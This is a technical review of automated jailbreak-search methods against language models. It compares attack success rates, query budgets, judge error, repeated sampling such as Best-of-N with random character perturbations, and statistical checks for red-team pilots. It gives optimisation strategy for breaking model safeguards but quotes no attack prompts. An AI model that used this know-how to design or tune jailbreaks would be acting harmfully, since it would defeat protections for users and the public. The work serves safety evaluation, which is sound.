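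Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR themselves, with the same attacker and evaluator models as TAP. On GPT-4-Turbo, TAP found jailbreaks for 84% of the behaviours with an average of 22.5 calls, compared with 44% and 47.1 calls for PAIR. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP found jailbreaks for 60% and PAIR for 24%, but TAP used an average of 116 calls and PAIR only 55, so some of the difference may come from the extra calls.

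Goel and colleagues' comparison with GPTFuzzer is the best controlled of the group. They ran both methods with 4,000 calls on the same 200 behaviours, used the same judge and the same model for altering templates, and gave GPTFuzzer their own engineering improvements, including the rule that drops a behaviour once a template has broken it. They also reran both with five times the budget, which shows how far the gap depends on the number of calls. (Their comparison with 16 other methods is weaker, because it takes the rivals' results from the HarmBench paper, where those methods had budgets of their own.)

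Methods with the same total budget can still differ in how they may divide it among behaviours. TurboFuzzLLM has an average of 20 calls per behaviour, but it can use calls left over from easy behaviours on hard ones. If 150 of the 200 behaviours take five calls each, the other 50 can have 65 each. A method with a fixed limit of 20 calls per behaviour could not reuse the leftover calls and would have to stop after 20 on the hard behaviours, even if it chose its prompts equally well.

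## Experiments on the feedback that guides the search

Bandit theory predicts that feedback gives a selection rule little guidance when nearly all attempts fail, when nearly all succeed, or when all arms succeed about equally often. Researchers have run several experiments on rare success, a few on near-universal success, and almost none on arms with similar success rates.

### When almost every attempt fails

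A tester who can't see inside the target usually learns only whether an attempt worked. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, argue that this yes/no feedback is too sparse to guide a search, because it reveals little about the steps leading up to a success. Their search uses a graded signal, the probability that the target will begin its response with a particular phrase of agreement. Calculating it requires the target's token probabilities, so the signal is available only for models that reveal them.

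They tested the method on 50 HarmBench behaviours over 15 iterations, and extended PAIR, which normally stops after three, to the same number. On Llama-2-7B, the graded search had broken about 19 behaviours by the third iteration and PAIR about 16. The other twelve iterations added about 11 for the graded search (37% of its total) and two for PAIR (11%). The graded signal therefore seems to matter most once the easy behaviours have been broken. But the two methods also rewrite prompts differently, and the graded search uses more computation. For each behaviour, it makes 240 ordinary calls and calculates the signal 1,920 times, which also requires running the target model.

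Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the signal more directly with an ablation. In this search, a language model compares prompts ranked by the signal and generates advice on how to write the next ones. They took ten behaviours on which the search had succeeded and gave the model the same prompts in the wrong order. The search then succeeded on five of the ten with the order reversed and on four with it shuffled.

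The drop from ten is probably exaggerated. The experimenters chose these behaviours because the search had succeeded on them, and the attacker model writes its prompts partly at random, so a repeat with the correct order might also have failed on a few. If the repeat had succeeded on seven, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The search also still used the true signal to decide which line of attack to continue, so the ablation removes only part of the graded feedback. No version of the method replaces the graded feedback with yes/no feedback.

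The quality of the attacker model matters too. With Mixtral as the attacker, the graded search succeeded on 88% of the behaviours on Llama-3-8B and PAIR on 66%. With the weaker Vicuna, the figures were 64% and 20%. A capable attacker can apparently make up for some of the information that yes/no feedback leaves out.

A graded signal is less useful when it comes from a model other than the target. Sabbaghi and colleagues attacked closed models using a signal calculated on open ones. Sending GPT-4o only the best-ranked prompt succeeded on 28% to 42% of behaviours, depending on the open model, while sending every prompt from the search succeeded on 78% to 94%. The signal therefore often ranked a prompt that failed above one that worked.

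Another response to rare success is to start with an easier target. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a reward more likely. For each request, the attacker writes six prompts and learns from how each one's reward differs from the group's average. If all six fail, there is no difference to learn from. The share of groups with both a success and a failure is 6% when 1% of prompts succeed, 47% when 10% succeed, and 97% when 50% succeed.

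Guo and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on three weakened copies of the target, beginning with the weakest. The reward for success stayed yes/no, with a bonus for successful prompts that differed from the others in their group. The attacker's reward rose steadily when it trained with the weakened copies, but not when it trained directly against the full-strength target.

This shows that easier targets provide a steadier signal, but not that they produce a better attacker. An attacker earns more rewards against a weakened target even if it learns nothing. Testing both attackers on the same full-strength target would separate the two effects, but the ablation reports only the reward curves. The finished system averaged 65% on eight models, compared with 52% for the best rival, but it was also trained on examples of existing jailbreaks, so its lead can't be attributed to the weakened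 targets alone.

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of rewards. Its search picks one of 17 ways to alter a prompt and has up to five attempts per behaviour. The researchers trained it against Qwen3-8B with three different rewards, using the same training budget for each. Their own graded signal comes from the target's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each word of its input.

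| How the search picks an alteration | Reward during training | Behaviours broken |
|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 64% |
| Always the same one | none | 74% |
| By a learned rule | yes/no | 82% |
| By a learned rule | judge's score from 0 to 10 | 88% |
| By a learned rule | attention signal | 96% |

Yes/no feedback alone accounts for 18 of the 32 points between random choice and the best version. Replacing it with the judge's score adds 6 points, and replacing it with the attention signal adds 14. Judging by the percentages in the main results, the test probably used 150 behaviours. If so, the 6-point gain could be due to chance, but the 14-point gain is about four times its standard error. The study gives only one figure for each reward, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

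Random choice broke 64% of the behaviours within five attempts, so the experiment shows only that a graded reward can help on a fairly easy target. The advantage might be larger on a hard target, where yes/no rewards are scarcer, but the experiment doesn't test that. The attention signal also requires access to the model's weights.

More detail in the reward doesn't always help. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a system built for Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, a contest between teams that attack models and teams that defend them. One of its attackers learned from a graded score, and the team added a penalty for being too direct early in a conversation. The better version of the penalty raised success by 0.75 to 2 percentage points on four targets. The percentages are multiples of 0.25, which suggests 400 conversations per figure, and gains this small could be due to chance.

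Yes/no feedback can also be enough when successes are uncommon, provided the search is long. Zymet and colleagues' bandit learned from yes/no verdicts on Llama-3-70B, where random choice succeeded on 8.8% of attempts. At that rate, 10,000 attempts yield about 880 successes, while 50 yield four or five. The expected number of successes within the budget is therefore a better guide to whether yes/no feedback is enough than the success rate alone.

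*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) combines a graded score with sharing results between strategies. Its search has 164 strategies but only ten tries per behaviour, so it keeps its learned preferences from one behaviour to the next. It arranges the strategies in a tree, and each result changes the preferences along the whole branch. Even if a run used all ten tries on each of the 520 behaviours in AdvBench, it would average only about 32 tries per strategy, so some sharing is probably necessary. But sharing can mislead the search if strategies on the same branch succeed at very different rates, as attacks in the same family do in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

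### When almost every attempt succeeds

When success is common, a tester can still detect some differences between attacks by setting a stricter standard for what counts as a successful response. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, which searches for templates that compress an attack spread over several messages into a single prompt. A language model proposes new templates based on how earlier ones performed, and the search keeps the best for the next generation. It stops when the scores of recent generations no longer vary much.

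The judge gives each response a score between 0 and 1. In preliminary runs, a score of 0.25 counted as a success. Kim and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.70 to restore what they call selection pressure, meaning differences in success that let a search favour some templates over others. The search then ran for five generations against GPT-4.1 and produced two new families of templates. Of all 230 trials, 44.8% succeeded.

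In this run, the new templates were no better than the best of the old ones. They succeeded on 47.5% and 37.5% of trials, while the three starting templates succeeded on 52%, 52% and 34%. The success rate fell from about 50% in the first generation to 38% in the last. Kim and colleagues also tested all five templates on five models, with 100 prompts for each pairing of template and model. In that test, the new templates had the highest success rates on GPT-4.1, and one of them had the highest average over the five models, at 36.6%. But the three starting templates averaged between 34.6% and 36.0%, so that lead is well within chance. The higher threshold kept the search going, but the evidence that it led to better templates is weak.

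In a baseline run, apparently at the lower threshold, 17 of 26 trials (65%) succeeded, so it is also doubtful that near-universal success was the original problem. The three templates succeeded on 6 of 9, 6 of 9 and 5 of 8 trials, so the search would have needed more trials to rank them at any threshold. Raising the threshold spread the starting templates' success rates out to between 34% and 52%, but with 50 trials each, chance alone could produce a spread that wide.

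A stricter threshold helps only if the arms differ more in their rates of very harmful responses than in their rates of mildly harmful ones. A tester can check this without extra calls by keeping the judge's raw scores and counting successes at several thresholds. A stricter threshold also makes success rarer, so setting it too high leaves too few successes to guide the search.

Researchers at the security company Dreadnode came closer to true saturation with an agent that chooses and runs attacks from instructions in plain English (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*). They tested it on Meta's Llama Scout with 68 harmful goals, three types of attack and five ways of presenting the request, including leaving it unaltered. Two of the attack types succeeded 100% of the time and the third, TAP, 96%. A rule that learned only from success could have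 gained at most 4 percentage points by choosing among them.

Of the three types, the two that always succeeded needed an average of 8.6 and 9.4 trials per goal, while TAP needed 25.4. Over 68 goals, using the type with the lowest average instead of TAP would save more than 1,100 trials. When every arm succeeds, a tester can therefore base the reward on the number of calls instead of on success.

The 100% figures may also depend on a lenient definition of success. Across all goals and settings, the system carried out 674 attacks and classed 401 as jailbreaks, 20 as partial compliance and 253 as refusals. Full jailbreaks make up 59.5% of attacks, but the study's headline success rate is 85%, which matches its count of 573 "findings" from the 674 attacks. Jailbreaks and partial compliance account for only 421 findings, so the other 152 were apparently attacks that the system had classed as refusals.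 The lowest severity band also contains exactly 152 findings.

The rates by attack type must use yet another measure, because no mixture of 96% and 100% averages 85%. They probably count a goal as broken if any version of the attack worked on it. Counting only full jailbreaks on single attacks might reveal differences that are not visible in the 100% figures. Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare the agent's choices with those of an expert or with random choice, so the study gives no evidence about how well the agent chooses attacks.

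### When the arms score alike

There is little published evidence for this case. The closest example is in *RedTWIZ*, where one part of the system chose among ten categories of harmful request, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Equal allocation across the categories gave a success rate of 84%, compared with 85% for UCB, 86.5% for Thompson sampling and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy. *RedTWIZ* does not attribute these results to a flat or "too smooth" landscape.

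If each figure comes from 200 conversations, as in the team's other tests, the largest gain is about one standard error. The two most successful rules, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, picked different categories most often (24% and 27% of their picks, respectively), yet their success rates were within a percentage point of each other. That would make sense if most categories were about equally easy, but the team doesn't report success rates by category.

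The same system also chose among seven types of attack. The team first ran a pilot of 200 tries, split equally among the types, then spent another 200 tries on each rule. The table shows success rates in the second stage.

| Target | Equal shares | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
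| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, learning from feedback adds 28 to 41.5 points. On Llama, the gain may be smaller than the table shows, because the team's counts for the seven types under equal shares add up to 164 successes (82%), not the stated total of 156. If the individual counts are right, the adaptive rules gained only 2 or 3 points.

The success rates of the individual attack types explain why. One type succeeded 55% of the time, and the other six succeeded between 79% and 93%. Dropping the weak type and choosing uniformly among the rest would have given 148 successes in 171 tries, or 87%, at least as good as any of the adaptive rules. The only useful thing for the rules to learn was therefore to avoid the weak type, and it made little difference which of the others they chose. Epsilon-greedy used one type for 147 of its 200 tries, while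 UCB used no type more than 57 times, but their success rates were only one percentage point apart.

### When the judge is wrong

Errors in the judge's verdicts, ignored so far, can make the search favour the wrong template. Suppose template A never works but the judge marks it as successful 5% of the time, while template B works 3% of the time and is always judged correctly. The search would measure success rates of 5% and 3% and favour A. More tries make this mistake more likely. A has about a 71% chance of being ahead after 100 tries of each template, and about a 99% chance after 1,000.

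The trouble comes from errors that differ between templates. If a template truly works with probability p, its measured success rate is

t × p + f × (1 − p),

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. If f were 5% for both templates and the judge recognised every real success, A would score 5% and B about 7.9%, which is the right order. An error rate that is the same everywhere only shrinks the gaps between templates. But templates change the form of the response as well as the chance of getting one, so there is little reason to expect equal error rates. A template that asks for a confident, detailed answer may get text that looks harmful but contains nothing useful.

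Even a good judge can make errors at the rate in this example. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 96 of 100 responses. The published accuracy scores imply that it wrongly flagged two of the 51 harmless ones, or 3.9%. With so few responses, the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%. Errors at this rate hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 64% and 96%, but they make a measured success rate of 3% almost uninformative.

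Judges may also favour long answers. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between a response's length and its score. The correlation doesn't prove bias, because refusals are short and deserve low scores. Comparing long and short answers that human readers rate as equally harmful would show whether length itself raises the score.

The risk is greatest when one judge both guides the search and scores the result. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh use a single judge this way and say that the reported success rate depends on that judge. They count a score of 7 out of 10 as a success for every method, whereas PAIR and TAP originally required a 10. In the Dreadnode study, the same model served as attacker and judge. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* cautions that some of the study's findings, 232 of which were rated critical, may reflect the scoring rather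 than real weaknesses.

Ziakas and colleagues trained their attackers with one safety classifier and scored the attacks with others. They argue that attacks that merely exploited the first classifier would have scored poorly with the others, and they take the high scores as a sign that this didn't happen. The argument is reasonable for errors that only one judge makes, but different judges can share a weakness. Sabbaghi and colleagues also checked every apparent jailbreak by hand, which is less work than checking every attempt. In the example above, reading 20 of template A's supposed successes would be enough to expose it.

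A search can also record failures that have nothing to do with the target. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running the agent sometimes refuses to set up a test because it interprets the tester's goal as harmful. If the search counts such a refusal as a failed attack, it will underrate attacks that it never tried.

### Checks to run before a search

A short pilot can show whether the feedback is informative enough to justify an adaptive search. The tester gives every arm the same number of tries, ideally on the same behaviours, and has a person read some of the apparent successes. If the pilot covers only part of the benchmark, the behaviours should be a random sample, because Shukla and colleagues found that a pilot with equal tries per arm settled on a poor jailbreak when the requests came in one particular order.

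The overall success rate is the first thing to check. If almost nothing works, the tester can look for a graded signal, results from earlier tests, or an easier model to learn on. If almost everything works, a stricter threshold or the number of calls may separate the experimental arms better.

The next check compares the spread of the arms' success rates with the spread that chance alone would produce. If K arms have m tries each, and arm i succeeds at rate pᵢ, the usual statistic is

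X² = Σᵢ m × (pᵢ − p)² / [p × (1 − p)],

where p is the success rate over all arms. If every arm truly has the same rate, X² averages about K − 1. A much larger value means that the arms really differ. The calculation is easy to apply to published counts, with m replaced by each arm's own number of tries when these are unequal.

| Arms compared | Tries per arm | Range of success rates | X² | Average if all arms were equal |
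|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' five templates, GPT-4.1 | 40–50 | 34–52% | 5.4 | 4 |
| *RedTWIZ*'s seven attack types, Llama 3.1 8B | 28–29 | 55–93% | 19.0 | 6 |
| The same without the weakest type | 28–29 | 79–93% | 3.1 | 5 |

The rates for the templates of Kim and colleagues range over 18 points, which looks like the spread that chance would produce. The seven attack types do differ, but only because of the weakest one. A low value means that the tester has no good reason yet to prefer one arm over another, and would need many more tries to find such a reason. It doesn't prove that the arms are equal, since a pilot with 29 tries per arm would often miss a gap of 10 points.

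A pilot also uses calls, so the comparison should include them. In *RedTWIZ*, the pilot took half of the 400 tries. It was worth running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Assuming that the pilot succeeded as often as equal shares did later, the pilot and Thompson sampling together gave about 199 successes, compared with 116 for equal shares throughout. On Llama, using the individual counts, the totals are about 332 and 328. In either case, the tester can use the pilot's results as starting counts for whichever rule comes next.

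The last check is whether the best arm differs between behaviours. If it does, a rule that always uses the overall winner will miss successes that other arms would have found. Counting the behaviours that at least one arm broke is not a reliable test, because luck inflates that count when responses vary at random. If each of five templates independently has a 40% chance of success on every behaviour, at least one will work on about 92% of behaviours, even though no template suits any behaviour better than the others.

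A second round of tries helps separate real differences between templates from luck in the pilot. For each behaviour that at least one template elicited in the pilot, the tester retries one template that worked and one that didn't. In the example, both groups succeed 40% of the time on the retry. If the templates that worked in the pilot do clearly better, some templates are better overall or better on particular behaviours. To find out which, the tester compares the templates that worked with the best overall template on the same behaviours. The tester has a reason to match templates to behaviours only if the templates that worked do better than the best overall template.

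## Repeated sampling as another way to spend the budget

All the searches so far use earlier results to decide what to try next. A tester can also keep trying without learning from the results. If the target samples its words at random, as chatbots usually do, the same prompt gets a different response each time. If it doesn't, small random changes to the prompt, such as misspellings, have much the same effect. This search needs no prior or attacker model, and it uses the judge's verdicts only to decide when to stop.

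### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, a tester has an even chance of success after 14 tries. With p = 0.1%, it takes 693.

A benchmark mixes behaviours with different values of p. Suppose half the behaviours on model X have p = 5% and half have p = 0.1%, while every behaviour on model Y has p = 1%.

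| Tries per behaviour | X, easier half | X, harder half | X, average | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 21% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 54% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The average for X rises substantially at every step in the table. Up to ten tries, the gains come almost entirely from the easier half of the behaviours. By 100 tries, the easier half has little room left to improve, and nearly all later gains come from the harder half. Putting the average single-try rate of 2.6% into the formula would predict 92% after 100 tries, far above the true 54%.

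Testing at a single budget can also rank two models in the wrong order. Y looks safer than X after ten tries but less safe after 100. A tester who reports the whole curve shows both results.

### Two demonstrations from 2024

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 random variations of each prompt, for instance by shuffling letters and changing capitals. The attack succeeded on 89% of behaviours with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding an optimised prefix raised success by up to 35%. The later conference version also reports success against OpenAI's o1 and against circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful text.

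A much smaller number of tries can also raise the success rate. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 450 harmful prompts, with 25 random variations of each prompt. The models used greedy decoding, so repeating an unaltered prompt would have produced the same response. For models with safety training, the variations raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model family. Changing scattered characters worked much better than inserting a random string.

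More tries also give the judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 25 harmless responses 22% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always. Vega and colleagues therefore counted a behaviour as broken only if the share of flagged responses exceeded a threshold, which they set using human labels. This threshold excludes some real but rare successes, which repeated sampling is good at finding.

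### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of tries roughly as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why this is surprising. By the formula above, the chance that a given behaviour remains unbroken falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. They confirmed this for individual behaviours in the Best-of-N data, which cover 159 HarmBench prompts. Yet the average over behaviours followed

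−log(ASR after n tries) ≈ a × n⁻ᵇ.

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are a = 3.64 and b = 0.395. These give success rates of 2.6%, 23%, 55% and 79% after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, nearly the same as for the invented model X. The two differ at 10,000 tries, where X reaches almost 100% and the fitted curve only 91%. Some behaviours evidently had success rates well below 0.1% per try on GPT-4o.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the share of behaviours with success rates near zero also follows a power law. The share with a rate below a small value x must be proportional to xᵇ. With b = 0.395, about 40 of every 100 behaviours with a rate below 1 in 1,000 also have a rate below 1 in 10,000. Once most behaviours are broken, each tenfold increase in tries therefore leaves about 40% of the remaining ones unbroken. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, where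 b is 0.256, the figure is 55%.

The explanation also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B. Success on that model rose faster than any power law because every prompt worked within the permitted number of tries, so there were no extremely hard behaviours to slow the average.

The hardest behaviours also use up most of the budget. The fitted curve for GPT-4o implies that a search that stops at the first success or after 10,000 tries makes about 1,400 calls per behaviour on average. Nearly two thirds of those calls go to the 9% of behaviours it fails to break.

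A power law over the observed range doesn't guarantee that the curve will keep rising. If some behaviours can never be elicited, the curve will level off below 100%, and it is hard to tell from 10,000 tries whether a behaviour's success rate is one in a million or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the pattern partly reflects the choice of benchmark problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat curve.

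### How well forecasts from small samples hold

A tester who has made 100 tries per behaviour may want to know what 10,000 would find. Even estimating success within the tries already made takes some care, because putting an observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives too low an answer on average. If c of n tries succeeded, an unbiased estimate for k tries is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. With one success in 100 tries, this gives 50% for k = 50, while the simple formula gives 39.5%.

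Schaeffer and colleagues forecast beyond the sample by fitting a distribution to each behaviour's success rate and calculating the curve from it. They treat a behaviour with no successes as having a rate somewhere below 1/n, rather than zero. On synthetic data, their estimate of the exponent b had about a tenth of the error of an estimate from a line fitted to the average curve. On real data, they checked only that the two methods agreed when both used all the results, and the agreement was looser for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems. So they haven't yet shown that the method can forecast a real jailbreak search.

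Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested forecasts on real models, though for a slightly different question. An attacker model writes many prompts that all ask for the same dangerous information, and each prompt has its own probability pᵢ of working. With one response per prompt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

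The forecast mainly concerns the highest of these probabilities. Jones and colleagues measure pᵢ for a small sample of prompts, take the ten highest, and transform each into −log(−log pᵢ). In theory, the logarithm of the share of prompts whose transformed value exceeds a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. They extend this line to larger numbers of prompts.

Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for a developer than ones that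 are too high, and 34% were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any responses, but an outsider usually can't. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses per prompt and looked for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the best prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. At 100 responses each, a pilot of 100 prompts takes 10,000 calls, so this method suits a developer better than an outsider with a small query budget.

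The forecasts can also help choose between attacker models before any attack has succeeded. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a model that uses little compute per prompt and one that uses more, given the same total compute budget. Over 223 settings, the forecasts led to the correct choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They assume that later prompts come from the same source as the sample, which is not true of a search that adapts to the target's responses.

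### A better prompt or more responses

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) study how to divide a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and sampling responses to it. They ran five prompt-optimising attacks, including PAIR and GCG, on four open-weight models and 100 HarmBench behaviours. They generated and judged many responses to every prompt produced during optimisation, so they could calculate afterwards what any division of the budget would have achieved, much as Shukla and colleagues did with their table of outcomes.

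One optimisation step took as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 additional responses, depending on the attack. For GCG the figure was 92, so stopping a run ten steps early frees enough computation to sample about 900 more responses. Most of the attacks nevertheless sample only one response at the end.

The table shows the percentage of behaviours broken with one response and then with 50.

| Attack | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training |
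|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61 / 96 | 71 / 96 | 1 / 8 | 1 / 4 |
| BEAST | 9 / 27 | 21 / 52 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| PAIR | 18 / 44 | 12 / 36 | 1 / 5 | 2 / 12 |
| GCG | 25 / 73 | 32 / 65 | 3 / 12 | 6 / 37 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37 / 84 | 37 / 68 | 4 / 13 | 12 / 54 |

Sampling more responses raised success by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute, and it matched the success of the standard attacks with up to 100 times less compute. The most efficient number of responses for matching the harm that the standard attacks produced was between 100 and 200.

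The order of two models can change with the number of responses, as it did for the invented X and Y. Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response and less safe with 50, although each gap is only about one standard error. The REINFORCE-GCG results are better evidence, since the two models are level with one response and 16 points apart with 50.

More responses also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Beyer and colleagues checked 400 responses that their judge had marked as harmful. Only 59% of the successes from single responses were actually harmful, and only 54% were where the judge had flagged just one of many responses to a behaviour. After correcting for this, they put GCG's success on Llama 3.1 at 25% with one response and 62% with 50. But the correction they describe, multiplying the original 32% by 59%, gives 19% for one response, so the published correction seems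 too small. The correction for 50 responses may also be too small, because it assumes the judge is unlikely to be wrong about all of several flagged responses. If the judge makes the same mistake on every response to a prompt, more flags add little evidence. Sampling more responses probably still raises the success rate, but exactly how much is uncertain.

Sampling does so well partly because the optimisation often achieves little. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced later prompts that worked better than the first. PAIR draws a response after every rewrite, so some of its apparent improvement may come only from having more tries. Even GCG mostly made refusals rarer without making the other responses more harmful.

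These results depend on measuring the budget in computation. In this study, a PAIR step uses as much computation as generating 35 responses, but only one call to the target. For an outsider with a limited number of calls, trying a rewritten prompt uses no more of the budget than repeating the old one, so even a small improvement can make the rewrite worthwhile. All four models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the best way to divide the budget may differ for larger ones.

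### Best-of-N against beam search

Sampling can also take place inside a search that has already learned something. Liu and Xiao (2025), in *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, start from AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies and uses a few of them to write one prompt per round. Their best-of-N version writes N prompts from the same strategies, sends them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Their beam search keeps the W best combinations of strategies, extends each with every unused strategy in a larger pool, and again keeps the best W. They tested both on 400 HarmBench behaviours:

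| Target | Original | N = 4 | N = 8 | W = 2 | W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 68.1% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.9% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 24.9% | 26.1% | 26.8% | 33.7% |

Liu and Xiao conclude that beam search is better, especially on o4-mini. However, N = 8 and W = 8 are not equal budgets. Best-of-N makes eight calls to the target per round. Beam search with W = 8 needs a pool of at least nine strategies, so it makes eight calls to score single strategies and at least 64 to score pairs, for a total of at least 72.

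Best-of-N is therefore more efficient for the two Llama models. With four calls per round, it beats the W = 2 beam search, which needs at least six, by more than 10 points. On o4-mini, beam search at W = 8 leads by 7.6 points but uses at least nine times as many calls. Best-of-N gained about 1.6 points on that model each time the number of calls doubled. If that continued, 72 calls would bring it to about 31%, within a few points of beam search. Running best-of-N with the same number of calls as beam search would show how much combining strategies adds.

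### When repetition pays

Suppose a prompt succeeds on a given behaviour with probability p₀, and a search could find one that succeeds with probability p₁. Repeating the first prompt takes 1/p₀ tries on average. The search is worthwhile only if it costs fewer than

1/p₀ − 1/p₁

calls. If p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 50%, that is 18 calls, which few searches can manage. If p₀ is 0.1%, it is 998, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. Repetition therefore suits behaviours that already succeed now and then, and selection suits harder ones. A tester who needs a reusable template can spread the cost of the search over many behaviours, and one lucky response is of little use to them anyway.

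Repeated sampling wastes the budget when each try has almost no chance of success. If that chance is one in a million, 10,000 tries have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. If a filter blocks the request every time, repeating it achieves nothing. Circuit breakers come close to this in the experiments of Beyer and colleagues, where sampling 50 responses never succeeded on more than 13% of behaviours.

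Correlated tries cause a less obvious loss. Suppose that 20% of an attacker model's prompts work a quarter of the time and the rest never work. A single try then succeeds 5% of the time, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, which is right if the tester uses a new prompt for each try. If the tester picks one prompt and repeats it 100 times, the chance is only 20%, because the other 80% of prompts never work. Choosing uniformly among templates reduces this risk by varying the prompt. The difference may be smaller in practice. Beyer and colleagues got similar results whether they spread responses over all the prompts in a run or drew them all from the last one, perhaps because prompts from the same run resemble one another.

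A tester can choose between repetition and selection during the search, since failures show which behaviours are hard. On model X, the first try at a randomly chosen behaviour has a 2.6% chance of success. After 50 failures, the behaviour has a 93% chance of belonging to the harder half, and the next try has only about a 0.5% chance of success. That is a good point to switch to a different attack.

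## Null results and how they are reported

Readers may take a search that uses up its query budget without a success as evidence that the model is safe. In this field, "null result" can mean either that no attack succeeded or that attacks succeeded but an adaptive rule found no more of them than uniform choice would have. The data support only an upper bound, on how often such attacks work in the first case and on how much the rule could have gained in the second, and that bound is often looser than "null" suggests.

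### What zero successes can rule out

As with repeated sampling, n independent tries with success rate p all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with n failures at the 95% level, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, so p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the rule of three, so after 300 attempts with no success, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

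A rate of 1% may still be too high. At that rate, a second tester who makes 300 tries of the same kind has a 95% chance of at least one success, and a 50% chance after 69 tries. If each try used a different behaviour, an average of 1% can also mean that one behaviour in 100 can be elicited on every try, so an attacker who wants that behaviour needs only one.

The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the 300. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, shows how much this matters. The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques that combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer wrote another 500 from the same techniques. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas,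 such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

| Target | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For the last two models, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of universal jailbreaks among random combinations, and the researchers' slightly different interval gives 0.4%. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. On the two weaker models, the expert's combinations were universal 12 and 26 times as often as random ones, so a low rate under random search is weak evidence of what a better search would find. The expert's 500 failures are not a random sample of the possible combinations, though they may be a random sample of what the same person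 would write next.

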